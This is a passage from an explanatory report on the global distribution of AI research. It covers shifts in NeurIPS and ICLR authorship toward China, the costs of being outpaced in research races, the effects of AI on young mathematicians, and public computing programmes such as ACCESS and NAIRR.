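|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
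| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

The change is too large for sampling error to explain, but the exact figures are less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 42% of authors in 2022 worked in the United States and 28% in China, which would make the American decline since then smaller. A separate analysis by *The Economist*, which 凤凰网 cites, found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started out in China, not 57%. Ma and Yang also had to leave out the 60% of authors without complete histories, so the American share is too low if company researchers in California fill in their profiles less often than students in Beijing.

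As with Ahmed and Wahed's estimates, a falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling numbers. KrASIA reports that NeurIPS received 38% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports net flows of researchers between countries. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제, gives the underlying numbers. The United States had gained 2,300 researchers with first degrees from other countries and lost 155 of its own graduates, a net gain of 2,145. China had gained 118 and lost 1,847, a net loss of 1,729.

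About 65% of the authors working in the United States took their first degree abroad, compared with 3% of those working in China. Roughly 1,250 of the US-based authors took their first degree in China, slightly more than the 1,214 who took theirs in the United States.

These "flows" compare where people studied with where they work now. Someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 2003 counts the same as someone who left in 2023, so China's net loss mostly reflects decisions made years ago. Retention rates are a better guide to recent changes because they are available for both 2022 and 2025. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 32% to 21%. In 2025, the United States kept 89% of its graduates, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%.

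More Chinese researchers could be staying in China after their first degree, or more could be returning from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang tested the second possibility by looking up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked in the United States. In 2025, 87 were still there, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. The sample is small, but it suggests that few established researchers have returned. The change seems to come mainly from younger people who never left, possibly because of better jobs in China, US visa restrictions or both.

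### Which institutions lead

헤럴드경제 lists the ten institutions with the most NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie data.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking |
| 2 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST (South Korea) |
| 4 | Stanford | Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking | University of Science and Technology of China |
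| 9 | Berkeley | Zhejiang |
| 10 | Illinois | Illinois |

In three years, four Asian universities replaced Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft, Meta and Berkeley in the top ten. Further down, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the published ranking.

Companies held three of the top ten places in 2022 and one in 2025. They may be publishing less of their research rather than doing less of it.

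According to KrASIA, another count of the same conference puts Tsinghua first, followed by Google, Peking and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. This count, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), is an analysis for AI World, a project that maps AI research, and covers all the accepted papers. It includes every active affiliation on a paper, so a Stanford professor with a second job at Google adds to both totals, whereas Ma and Yang assigned each person to one current employer. Google's drop from first to seventh may therefore overstate how much its presence at the conference has shrunk.

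Chinese institutions have a similar lead at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. In *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, Xin reports an analysis by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy of the 50 institutions with the most papers in 2026. Mainland China had about 44% of this group's total, the United States 32% and Hong Kong 7.7%. Tsinghua had 332 papers, about twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. The figures leave out every institution below the top 50, so they don't support the claim by some social media users that China and Hong Kong together produced more than half of all the papers.

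The United States did better among the 4% of accepted papers that ICLR chose for talks. It had 40.5% of the institutional credits for these oral papers and China had 28.8%, according to Data Party THU. Tsinghua had 19 oral papers, more than any other institution, and its papers were chosen for talks slightly more often than average. The gap must therefore come from other Chinese institutions, which had many accepted papers but relatively few talks.

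### Different leaders or a larger share

A ranking shows the order of institutions but not what share of all papers the top ones produce. If the top ten universities each produce 3% of papers and ten others later replace them with 3% each, the top ten is entirely different but concentration is the same.

The evidence that leading institutions' share of published papers has grown is fairly old. Ahmed and Wahed found that companies and top-50 universities gained share at AI conferences up to 2019, while lower-ranked universities lost it. Nobody has repeated their analysis with papers from the 2020s.

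*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in peer review, gives newer figures for ICLR. In 2023, 27.0% of the conference's most highly rated papers had a first author at one of the ten leading institutions, and in 2024 the share was 26.7%. These figures show no sign of a rapid increase, but they cover only a few hundred papers a year, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

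There is better evidence of growing inequality between countries. Bianchini and colleagues collected about 5 million AI publications from 2000 to 2024 and measured inequality with the mean log deviation:

*MLD = (1/N) Σᵢ ln(μ ÷ yᵢ)*

*yᵢ* is the number of publications from country *i*, *μ* is the average and *N* is the number of countries. The measure is 0 if all countries publish equally, and it is very sensitive to countries that publish very little. It is 0.51 for two countries with 90 and 10 papers, and 1.61 for two with 99 and 1.

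By this measure, inequality in AI publications rose sharply over the past decade, while inequality in research as a whole stayed about the same or fell slightly. The results were similar for papers that acknowledged a supercomputer and for the AI papers among them. China and the United States accounted for much of the growth.

Supercomputing power has also become more concentrated. Bianchini and colleagues found that the top 5% of countries (about three of the 56 in the data) had 58% of the computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers in 1993 and 65% in 2023. The list leaves out machines whose owners don't submit them, including many company clusters, so it is a rough guide to the computing power available for AI.

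Inequality between countries can rise while inequality between universities falls. If 200 Chinese universities each published a few more AI papers, China would pull further ahead of most countries, but the papers would be spread over more institutions. The results of Bianchini and colleagues are therefore compatible with output becoming either more or less concentrated among universities.

Companies now build nearly all notable AI models, so this kind of output has become more concentrated in companies, even if papers have not.

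### China as a test of catching up

Chinese universities have overtaken the universities that led AI in 2012, which suggests that those leaders were not the only ones that could afford to compete. But most of the Chinese universities near the top were already strong. In the 2018 QS ranking that Ahmed and Wahed used, Tsinghua and Peking were in the top 50, as was South Korea's KAIST, while Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and the University of Science and Technology of China were between 51st and 100th. None of the newcomers to the top ten were ranked between 201 and 500, the bands that lost most in their study.

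Chinese universities also had unusual advantages. The Chinese government pays generously for some research computing, and China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). A large supply of students helps professors who need junior researchers, so China's rise fits the view that labour drives output. *The Economist* ranked universities by how many NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degrees there, and nine of the top ten were Chinese. Tsinghua was first with 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT.

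The argument that computing power decides who publishes fits China less well. Bianchini and colleagues cite estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China had 15%. Yet more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States that year. One explanation is that most conference papers need few GPUs, as Hao and colleagues found. Another is that companies own most of the American machines, so a professor in Shanghai may have about as many GPUs as a professor in Illinois. The United States still leads in notable models, which require a lot of computing power.

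The staff of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds leading open-weight models, provide some evidence on whether Chinese universities caught up by relying on people who trained in the United States. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, studied the careers of people who wrote the company's papers. Stanford HAI, a partner in the project, reports that the first study covered 223 people who wrote five of these papers, and that more than half had never left China to study or work. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent one year there.

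A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had done the same. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The study shows that researchers can help build leading models without training abroad. But China may still have needed foreign training, because the 80 authors with an American affiliation had the strongest records, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. The study also covers only one very successful company, whose staff may not resemble Chinese researchers in general.

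China's rise is good evidence that universities outside the United States and Europe can join the leading group if they have money and many able students, but weak evidence that a university with neither can.

### Europe, India and Africa

In 2025, Europe, not counting Britain, employed 6.9% of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie study, and Britain employed 3.0%. Singapore, with less than a tenth of Britain's population, employed 2.6%. The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but the share of authors with a European first degree had fallen from 7.2% to 6.4%.

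AI World reports that the top European contributions to ICLR in 2026 came, as usual, from Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the European Union. Among the 100 leading institutions outside the United States and China, those in Singapore and South Korea together were competitive with those in all 27 EU countries. Europe looks stronger in data from Bianchini and colleagues, which show the EU as a major producer of AI research that uses supercomputers. Those data include many applied papers, in fields such as chemistry and physics, that conference counts miss.

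India's position has weakened. The share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from India fell from 6.2% in 2022 to 4.0% (about 410 people in the sample) in 2025. The share of these graduates working in the United States also fell. No Indian institution appeared in the ranking in either year. India trains many people who go on to lead AI research elsewhere. In 2019, they made up 11% of NeurIPS authors working in the United States, as many as came from Europe.

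There are no precise figures for Africa, but its share must be very small. In the Carnegie study, 92.1% of authors worked in China, the United States, Europe, South Korea, Britain or Singapore. The remaining 7.9% worked in the rest of the world, which includes Canada, Japan, Australia and India.

Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, studied where authors at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS worked between 2006 and 2025. They found that low- and middle-income countries were under-represented and that the imbalance had grown in recent years. China is an exception: the World Bank classed it as an upper-middle-income country in 2024, but its representation has clearly grown. They also found that Africa was almost absent from the Top500 list of supercomputers, and they argue that a shortage of computing power keeps researchers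 in poorer countries out of AI. This is plausible, but these countries also have fewer funded PhD places, and their researchers may struggle to get visas or pay for conference travel.

### How much acceptance depends on reputation

Some of the leaders' share could reflect their reputation rather than their work. The best test is to show reviewers the same papers with and without the authors' names.

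Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested whether knowing who wrote a paper affected reviewers' recommendations at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58 for papers from top universities, 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from top companies. A paper from a top university with a 25% chance of a positive recommendation from a reviewer who didn't know its origin would have about a 34% chance from one who did.

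NeurIPS and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, which should remove much of this advantage. Some remains because many authors post their papers online before the reviews are finished, and reviewers may recognise the papers. Hiding names also doesn't reduce the advantages that come from better equipment, more colleagues to comment on a draft or experience of what reviewers want.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 in which two committees judged the same papers, and the second accepted only 48% of those the first accepted. Luck matters less to Tsinghua, which submits hundreds of papers, than to a small university that submits two and may disappear from the statistics for a year if both are rejected.

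AI reviewers could increase the leaders' share. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, pairs of ICLR papers and asked it to choose the better one. They combined the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper *i* a quality score *βᵢ* and assumes that:

*probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)*

The scores that best explain all the choices produce a ranking of the whole conference. The table shows the percentage of top-rated papers whose first author worked at one of the ten leading institutions.

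| Conference | Human reviewers | AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 27.0% | 43.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26.7% | 37.2% |

The model's prompt had fields for the title, abstract, captions and main text, but not for the authors' names. The model may have recognised some famous papers from its training data, which would help explain why the gap was larger for the older conference. It may also have favoured polished writing and large experiments, which rich institutions can produce more easily. It accepted 56% of robotics papers and 12% of learning theory papers, whereas human reviewers accepted 32% and 50%. If leading institutions do more applied work, this difference alone could raise their share.

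The papers that the AI ranking selected at ICLR 2024 averaged 20.0 citations, and those that human reviewers accepted averaged 19.4, so favouring leading institutions did not obviously make the AI ranking's selection less influential. But citations partly reflect reputation, and the papers that people accepted also benefited from appearing at the conference, so this comparison can't show which selection was fairer.

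## What happens to researchers who are outpaced

A researcher can be beaten to a single result by another group, or fall behind year after year because competitors have more people and computing power. Economists have measured the harm from being beaten once quite precisely in structural biology, which studies the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. There is much less evidence on people who keep falling behind, and most of it comes from surveys and essays.

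### The cost of coming second

In most fields it is hard to tell who lost a race to publish, because papers on the same question use different methods and many losers never publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure there before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper does. It therefore also has records of finished projects that never appeared in a journal.

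Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if they had independently deposited structures of the same molecule, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The winner was the team whose structure became public first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden, and Irvine's structure became public two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

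On average, losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish and nearly 20% less likely to get into one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the combined total for the winning and losing papers. Most of this citation gap came from the journals where the papers appeared, and adjusting for journal reduced it to 4%.

Most of the gap between winners and losers is probably an effect of losing, rather than a sign that the winners were stronger labs. Hill and Stein found it hard to predict the winner from a team's experience or its university's prestige, and they adjusted for such differences.

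Losing also had a small effect on careers. Five years later, the losers were 6% less likely to be depositing structures and 2% less likely to be publishing in the life and medical sciences at all. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, with a drop of 34% for novices and 16% for experienced researchers.

Reputation affected citations more than coming first did. When a well-known lab competed with a little-known one, the well-known lab received 65% of the citations to their two papers if it came first and 54% if it came second. A little-known lab that came first received 46%. The difference between coming first and second was therefore 11 percentage points, and the difference between being well known and little known was 19. Some of the 19 points may reflect better papers by the well-known labs, since two labs can solve the same structure and write about it differently.

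Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a paper they had just submitted.

| Outcome | Researchers' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% |

The imagined case did not match the races exactly, but Hill and Stein found that the researchers were too pessimistic even when their answers were compared with the most similar projects. This fear may make research worse. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on less sought-after proteins, but produced significantly lower-quality work.

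### What carries over to AI

Hill and Stein chose structural biology because its races are unusually clear, and they doubt that anyone could measure the effect of losing one as well in another field. A protein structure has one right answer, so the second team can add little. Two AI papers on the same question usually differ in their methods, data or experiments, so the second can still be useful. Losing may therefore do less harm in AI. It may do more harm when a paper's main claim is the best score on a benchmark, because that claim stops being true as soon as a rival scores higher.

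AI researchers also tend to learn sooner that they have lost, because many post papers online before peer review. In the survey, 80% of structural biologists rarely or never did this. A group that finds out early can change its project. Structural biologists who lost before depositing their own structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than those who lost afterwards. They used the extra time to add structures and analyse what the protein does, and they often built on the winner's results.

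But Hill and Stein studied near ties, which either team could have won. A large company will probably finish long before a competing group with four GPUs, and will probably do so again on the group's next project. The citation figures also leave out projects that researchers never started because they expected to lose. Being outpaced could therefore do much more total harm to researchers in AI than losing one race does in structural biology.

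### What an outpaced group can do

In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) list about a dozen options for academics who can't match companies' computing power. Both are tenured professors who study AI in video games, and they wrote mainly for younger colleagues. Their advice comes from experience, and the essay has no data on how well each option works.

Competing directly is the hardest option. With $50,000 for cloud computing, a group can run a somewhat larger experiment than usual. Training a program to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft took nine days on 720 GPUs, which Togelius and Yannakakis estimate cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Most experiments also fail several times before they work. Large projects are also hard to staff, because PhD students need several first-author papers to get a job, and a large project can occupy many people for months or years and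 produce a paper with only one first author.

A group can instead test its idea on a simplified problem, or develop small models that run on devices such as cars. This work is cheap but attracts less attention and funding, and some subjects, including language, are hard to study at a small scale. Groups can also study models that companies have released, to work out how they function or find ways to break them. Many academics now do this, according to data from Hao and colleagues.

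Togelius and Yannakakis themselves mostly use the strategy of changing subject. They helped to found research on software that generates game content such as levels. This research was obscure at first but later became useful for training AI agents to cope with unfamiliar situations. Leading conferences may reject papers on a niche subject, and the subject may never become important. Companies have also moved into mathematics and biology since 2023, so they may enter a subject they ignore today before a PhD student working on it has finished.

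Academics can find neglected problems in other departments at their own university. Togelius and Yannakakis mention projects with urban designers, an anthropologist and a chemist. Such partners often have data that companies lack, and building a dataset with them requires expertise and labour more than GPUs. A dataset built at a university can be very influential, as was ImageNet, which AlexNet's developers used in 2012.

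Academics can also try ideas that companies consider too unpromising, as neural networks once were, or too embarrassing. Togelius, for example, worked on a writing tool that suggested words in the style of Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire, to question what such tools treat as neutral English.

The remaining options are to work with a company, start one, or leave. A company partner may not let academics publish everything. A start-up can provide real-world data, but an early investment of a few million dollars doesn't pay for experiments on OpenAI's scale, and most start-ups have to focus on a product.

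Researchers can also stay and settle for small questions. Togelius and Yannakakis say this works best for people who already have a permanent job, and the same is true of most of their riskier suggestions. A tenured professor can spend five years on an idea that fails and keep their job, but a PhD student who does so may not get another post. Togelius and Yannakakis therefore ask universities to reward ambitious failures, to stop expecting researchers to publish regularly at top conferences, and to stop making grants a condition of hiring and promotion. A department that made these changes alone would risk losing grant money to its rivals.

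### Whether the range of topics has narrowed

AI research could become more varied if outpaced groups change subject. If they follow everyone else to the most successful methods, it will become narrower, and more groups will compete to solve the same problems.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for AI papers among 1.84 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without peer review. Their data end in August 2020. They used software that identifies topics from words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, and kept more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" depends on how evenly papers cover the topics. The Weitzman measure depends on how different the topics are from one another, whatever their size. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two:

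*D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*

*pᵢ* is topic *i*'s share of the research, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is large if papers seldom combine them. If two topics are 0.8 apart, *D* is 0.40 when each has half the research and 0.14 when one has 90%. If they are only 0.2 apart and each has half, *D* is 0.10.

Balance and the Rao–Stirling measure rose sharply after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, and stopped rising in about 2017. The Weitzman measure grew and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used another method of finding topics, and when they used the same number of papers from each year. They have good evidence that diversity stopped growing, but only hints that it declined.

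Papers with company authors were less varied than others on all three measures, in random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, computer vision and recommendation systems, while academics did more on health, law and ethics. The comparison between individual organisations is weaker, because only three of the twelve estimated differences between companies and other organisations in balance and the Rao–Stirling measure are statistically significant at the 5% level.

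MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft had some of the narrowest ranges of AI research for the amount they published, though these estimates are imprecise. Smaller universities may therefore add variety to the field. But Klinger and colleagues concede that some of this variety could be unhealthy, if academics stick to older methods because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones.

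They also note that relative measures can miss growth in the number of ideas people explore, since a topic's share can fall even as more people work on it.

Older topics have made up a smaller share of AI papers since 2022, although the number of papers on them has not fallen. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue, which covers language processing, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 a year, while the number on older topics, such as recognising names in text, stayed about the same.

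*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of scientific papers before and after language models came into wide use. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but computer science papers became more similar. The study attributes this to computer scientists' tendency to concentrate on new areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Much of the similarity between papers came from their standard format.

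Both studies suggest that more computer scientists now work on the same subjects. Neither separates well-resourced groups from outpaced ones, so they don't show which groups moved toward those subjects and which moved away.

### Young mathematicians in 2026

Most mathematicians don't need a GPU cluster, and until recently few had to compete with companies. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in October the company released solutions to more than 700 open problems. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

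Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about such results. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions in at least five countries between 17 September and 8 October, almost all before OpenAI's October release. About 85% of respondents were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

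The table shows the main results. Most of the percentages come from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), a commentary on the survey.

| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
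| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% enjoy it |

The first question was only about whether the chance of staying had gone up or down over the previous couple of months. Someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone who had decided to quit, so the survey doesn't show that 70% of young mathematicians plan to leave.

The sample may also be more worried than young mathematicians in general. Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT asked contacts to share the survey through department mailing lists and group chats, and people with strong feelings were more likely to spend time on it. They call it an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, however, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia,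 from new graduate students to famous professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic.

AI may not be the only reason for the gloom. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists for *Before the Exodus?* soon after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Young mathematicians in the United States face some of the same funding uncertainty. But the mathematics survey covered a much shorter and later period, and many of its respondents described in detail how AI had affected their work.

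Several respondents had changed what they worked on or how much they told others. One had dropped at least two projects because an AI system might solve a well-known conjecture after months of human work. Another was afraid to discuss unfinished research. A third described a visiting student who saw a lab's unfinished work and then sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent said mathematicians can no longer publish partial results because someone may quickly post a full solution.

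Structural biologists greatly overestimated the danger from rivals, and mathematicians may be making the same mistake. But the danger to mathematicians is changing much faster, since a company can try hundreds of problems at once. Coming second may also be worse in mathematics. Hill and Stein suggest that repeating a result has some value in an experimental science that it may lack in pure mathematics.

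Other respondents had benefited from AI. Some said it helped them understand papers, find known results or pursue several projects at once, and one found it at least as helpful as their supervisor.

Access to AI depended partly on what people could afford. Among the 181 respondents who said how they paid for subscriptions, 62% used their own money, 23% had access through their university, and 20% through a supervisor or research group (respondents could choose more than one answer). DeepTech reported that about 17% of the whole sample paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Inequality in access to computing power was one of the concerns on which respondents agreed most, whatever their general view of AI. One respondent feared that the job market would become a struggle between those who could afford the best models and those who couldn't.

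*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that, when hiring, departments rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and mentoring. This would protect a good mathematician whose theorem an AI system proved first. However, departments can't interview everyone at length, so if papers count for less, committees may put even more weight on a candidate's university and supervisor when deciding whom to invite.

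### Which institutions use AI in mathematics

If AI mainly helped rich universities, they should produce an unusually large share of the mathematics done with it. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) provide the first figures in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They collected 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and used a language model to identify 3,575 whose authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 of these, AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for example by constructing part of a proof. Such papers rose from 1.4% of all submissions in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August.

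MIT had the most of these papers (35), followed by the University of Science and Technology of China (34), Stanford (33) and Peking University (31). ETH Zurich, Tsinghua and Cambridge had 27 each. Most of these elite universities also lead in other measures of research. But the papers came from 744 institutions. MIT was involved in only 2% of them, and the seven universities together in at most 12.5%.

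Jin and colleagues describe use as highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.61 for institutions. This is hard to interpret without the same figure for all mathematics papers, because large departments publish more papers of every kind. The calculation also leaves out universities with no such papers, which makes the spread look more equal than it is. The coefficient's rise from 0.38 in March to 0.47 in August doesn't establish that a few universities were pulling ahead. When there are few papers, most listed institutions have only one, which alone makes the coefficient low.

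The figures cover only disclosed use. Some respondents to the mathematicians' survey suspected that colleagues were hiding how much they used AI. If disclosure is more common at some universities than at others, the ranking partly reflects differences in honesty or local rules. Jin and colleagues also had not finished checking the language model's classifications by hand.

The United States had 33.7% of the authors whose location was known, China had 32.9%, and Britain was third with 7.7%. These shares divide each paper's credit among its authors.

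### Two disputes over credit

Two cases in September 2026 raised the question of whether companies had benefited from researchers' unpublished work. The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's use of its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) report the two accounts.

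In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. Like the structural biologists who lost a race early, they moved on to a different result. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, so this was also a contest between two companies.

The other dispute began when Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely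 that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Two groups can reach the same result independently, especially when they use the same databases or build on the same published methods, so timing alone proves little. The Protein Data Bank records when each team deposited its structure, which lets outsiders establish who had finished what, but they can't easily check what a company's employees knew or how its models were trained. Academics who are unsure may keep their best ideas away from the AI tools that would help them compete.

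### Whether AI agents replace students or reward computing power

Elite universities publish more partly because their professors have more funded researchers. AI agents could reduce this advantage by doing some of the work of students and postdocs. A $200-a-month subscription costs $2,400 a year, less than 4% of the median postdoc's salary in a computing department. A professor at a teaching college who cannot afford a postdoc may be able to afford the subscription. It does not replace a postdoc, because someone still has to choose the problem and check the answer.

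Agents could also increase the advantage of large groups. If each student can manage several agents, a professor with ten students gains more than a professor with one. The effect depends largely on whether cheap subscriptions continue to offer models nearly as good as the best that companies have. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations took 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Few universities could pay for a search on that scale, even if a company offered them the same model.

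In AI research, agents may make GPUs more important. Suppose again that an experiment takes group A 180 days on four GPUs and group B 18 days on 64, and that each group also needs 30 days to write the code. If an agent reduces the coding to one day, A finishes in 181 days instead of 210, and B finishes in 19 days instead of 48. The agent makes A about 1.2 times as fast and B about 2.5 times as fast. A gains less because it spends most of its time waiting for its GPUs.

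Mathematicians seldom have to wait for experiments, so agents are more likely to help small mathematics departments. The wide spread of institutions in Jin and colleagues' data is consistent with this. But nobody has yet compared universities' shares of research in mathematics or AI before and after they began to use agents.

Universities could also lose future researchers if professors replace students with AI agents. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey worried that an administrator would choose $2,000 worth of AI use over a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year. Another wrote a first paper only because an older student needed help with some simple, tedious calculations. An AI system could now do them easily, but the project gave the respondent a mentor for the rest of the PhD.

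## Whether shared computing and wider funding change who produces results

Each explanation of the gap between universities suggests its own remedy, and each remedy depends on conditions that may not hold.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Too few GPUs | Free time on public machines | Poorer universities have the people and skills to use it |
| Too few junior researchers | Money for students and postdocs at less prestigious universities | Good applicants take the places and do as much research there as they would elsewhere |
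| Departures to companies | Better academic pay, or company GPUs for those who stay | Modest improvements change people's decisions |
| Good ideas matter more than GPUs | Public models that anyone can download | Researchers can do influential work without training such models themselves |

### How a researcher gets computing time

NSF helps pay for supercomputers around the United States, and its ACCESS programme lets researchers apply for free time on them. ACCESS replaced the XSEDE programme in September 2022. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that XSEDE awarded most of its computing time based on detailed proposals, which a board reviewed four times a year. ACCESS requires much less paperwork for small requests. The table combines ACCESS's rules with the limits in its *Use credits*.

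| Level | Most credits per project | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | About two weeks |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | About two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three to five pages | About two weeks |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | A full proposal | Twice a year |

A credit is worth about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. An hour on a GPU takes more credits, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and each machine has its own exchange rate. Successful applicants get half their credits at first and exchange them for time on a particular machine, whose operator can refuse the exchange. They get the other half after submitting a short progress report.

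If a machine charges 50 credits per GPU-hour, a Discover project provides 30,000 GPU-hours. The ten-run test of a one-billion-parameter model, which takes 180 days on a group's own four A100s, needs about 17,000. With 40 GPUs free at once, the group could finish in 18 days of computing without buying anything. The first half of the credits would cover only eight runs, so the group would have to write its progress report before starting the last two.

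The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began in January 2024, works in a similar way but is specifically for AI. Researchers can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and reviewers consider proposals about once a month, according to NAIRR Pilot slides. UCR Research Computing's campus guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), recommends starting with a three-month trial project to show that the code works on many GPUs. It also lists training jobs on hundreds of A100s or H100s, experimental chips, and credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

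The NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing time.

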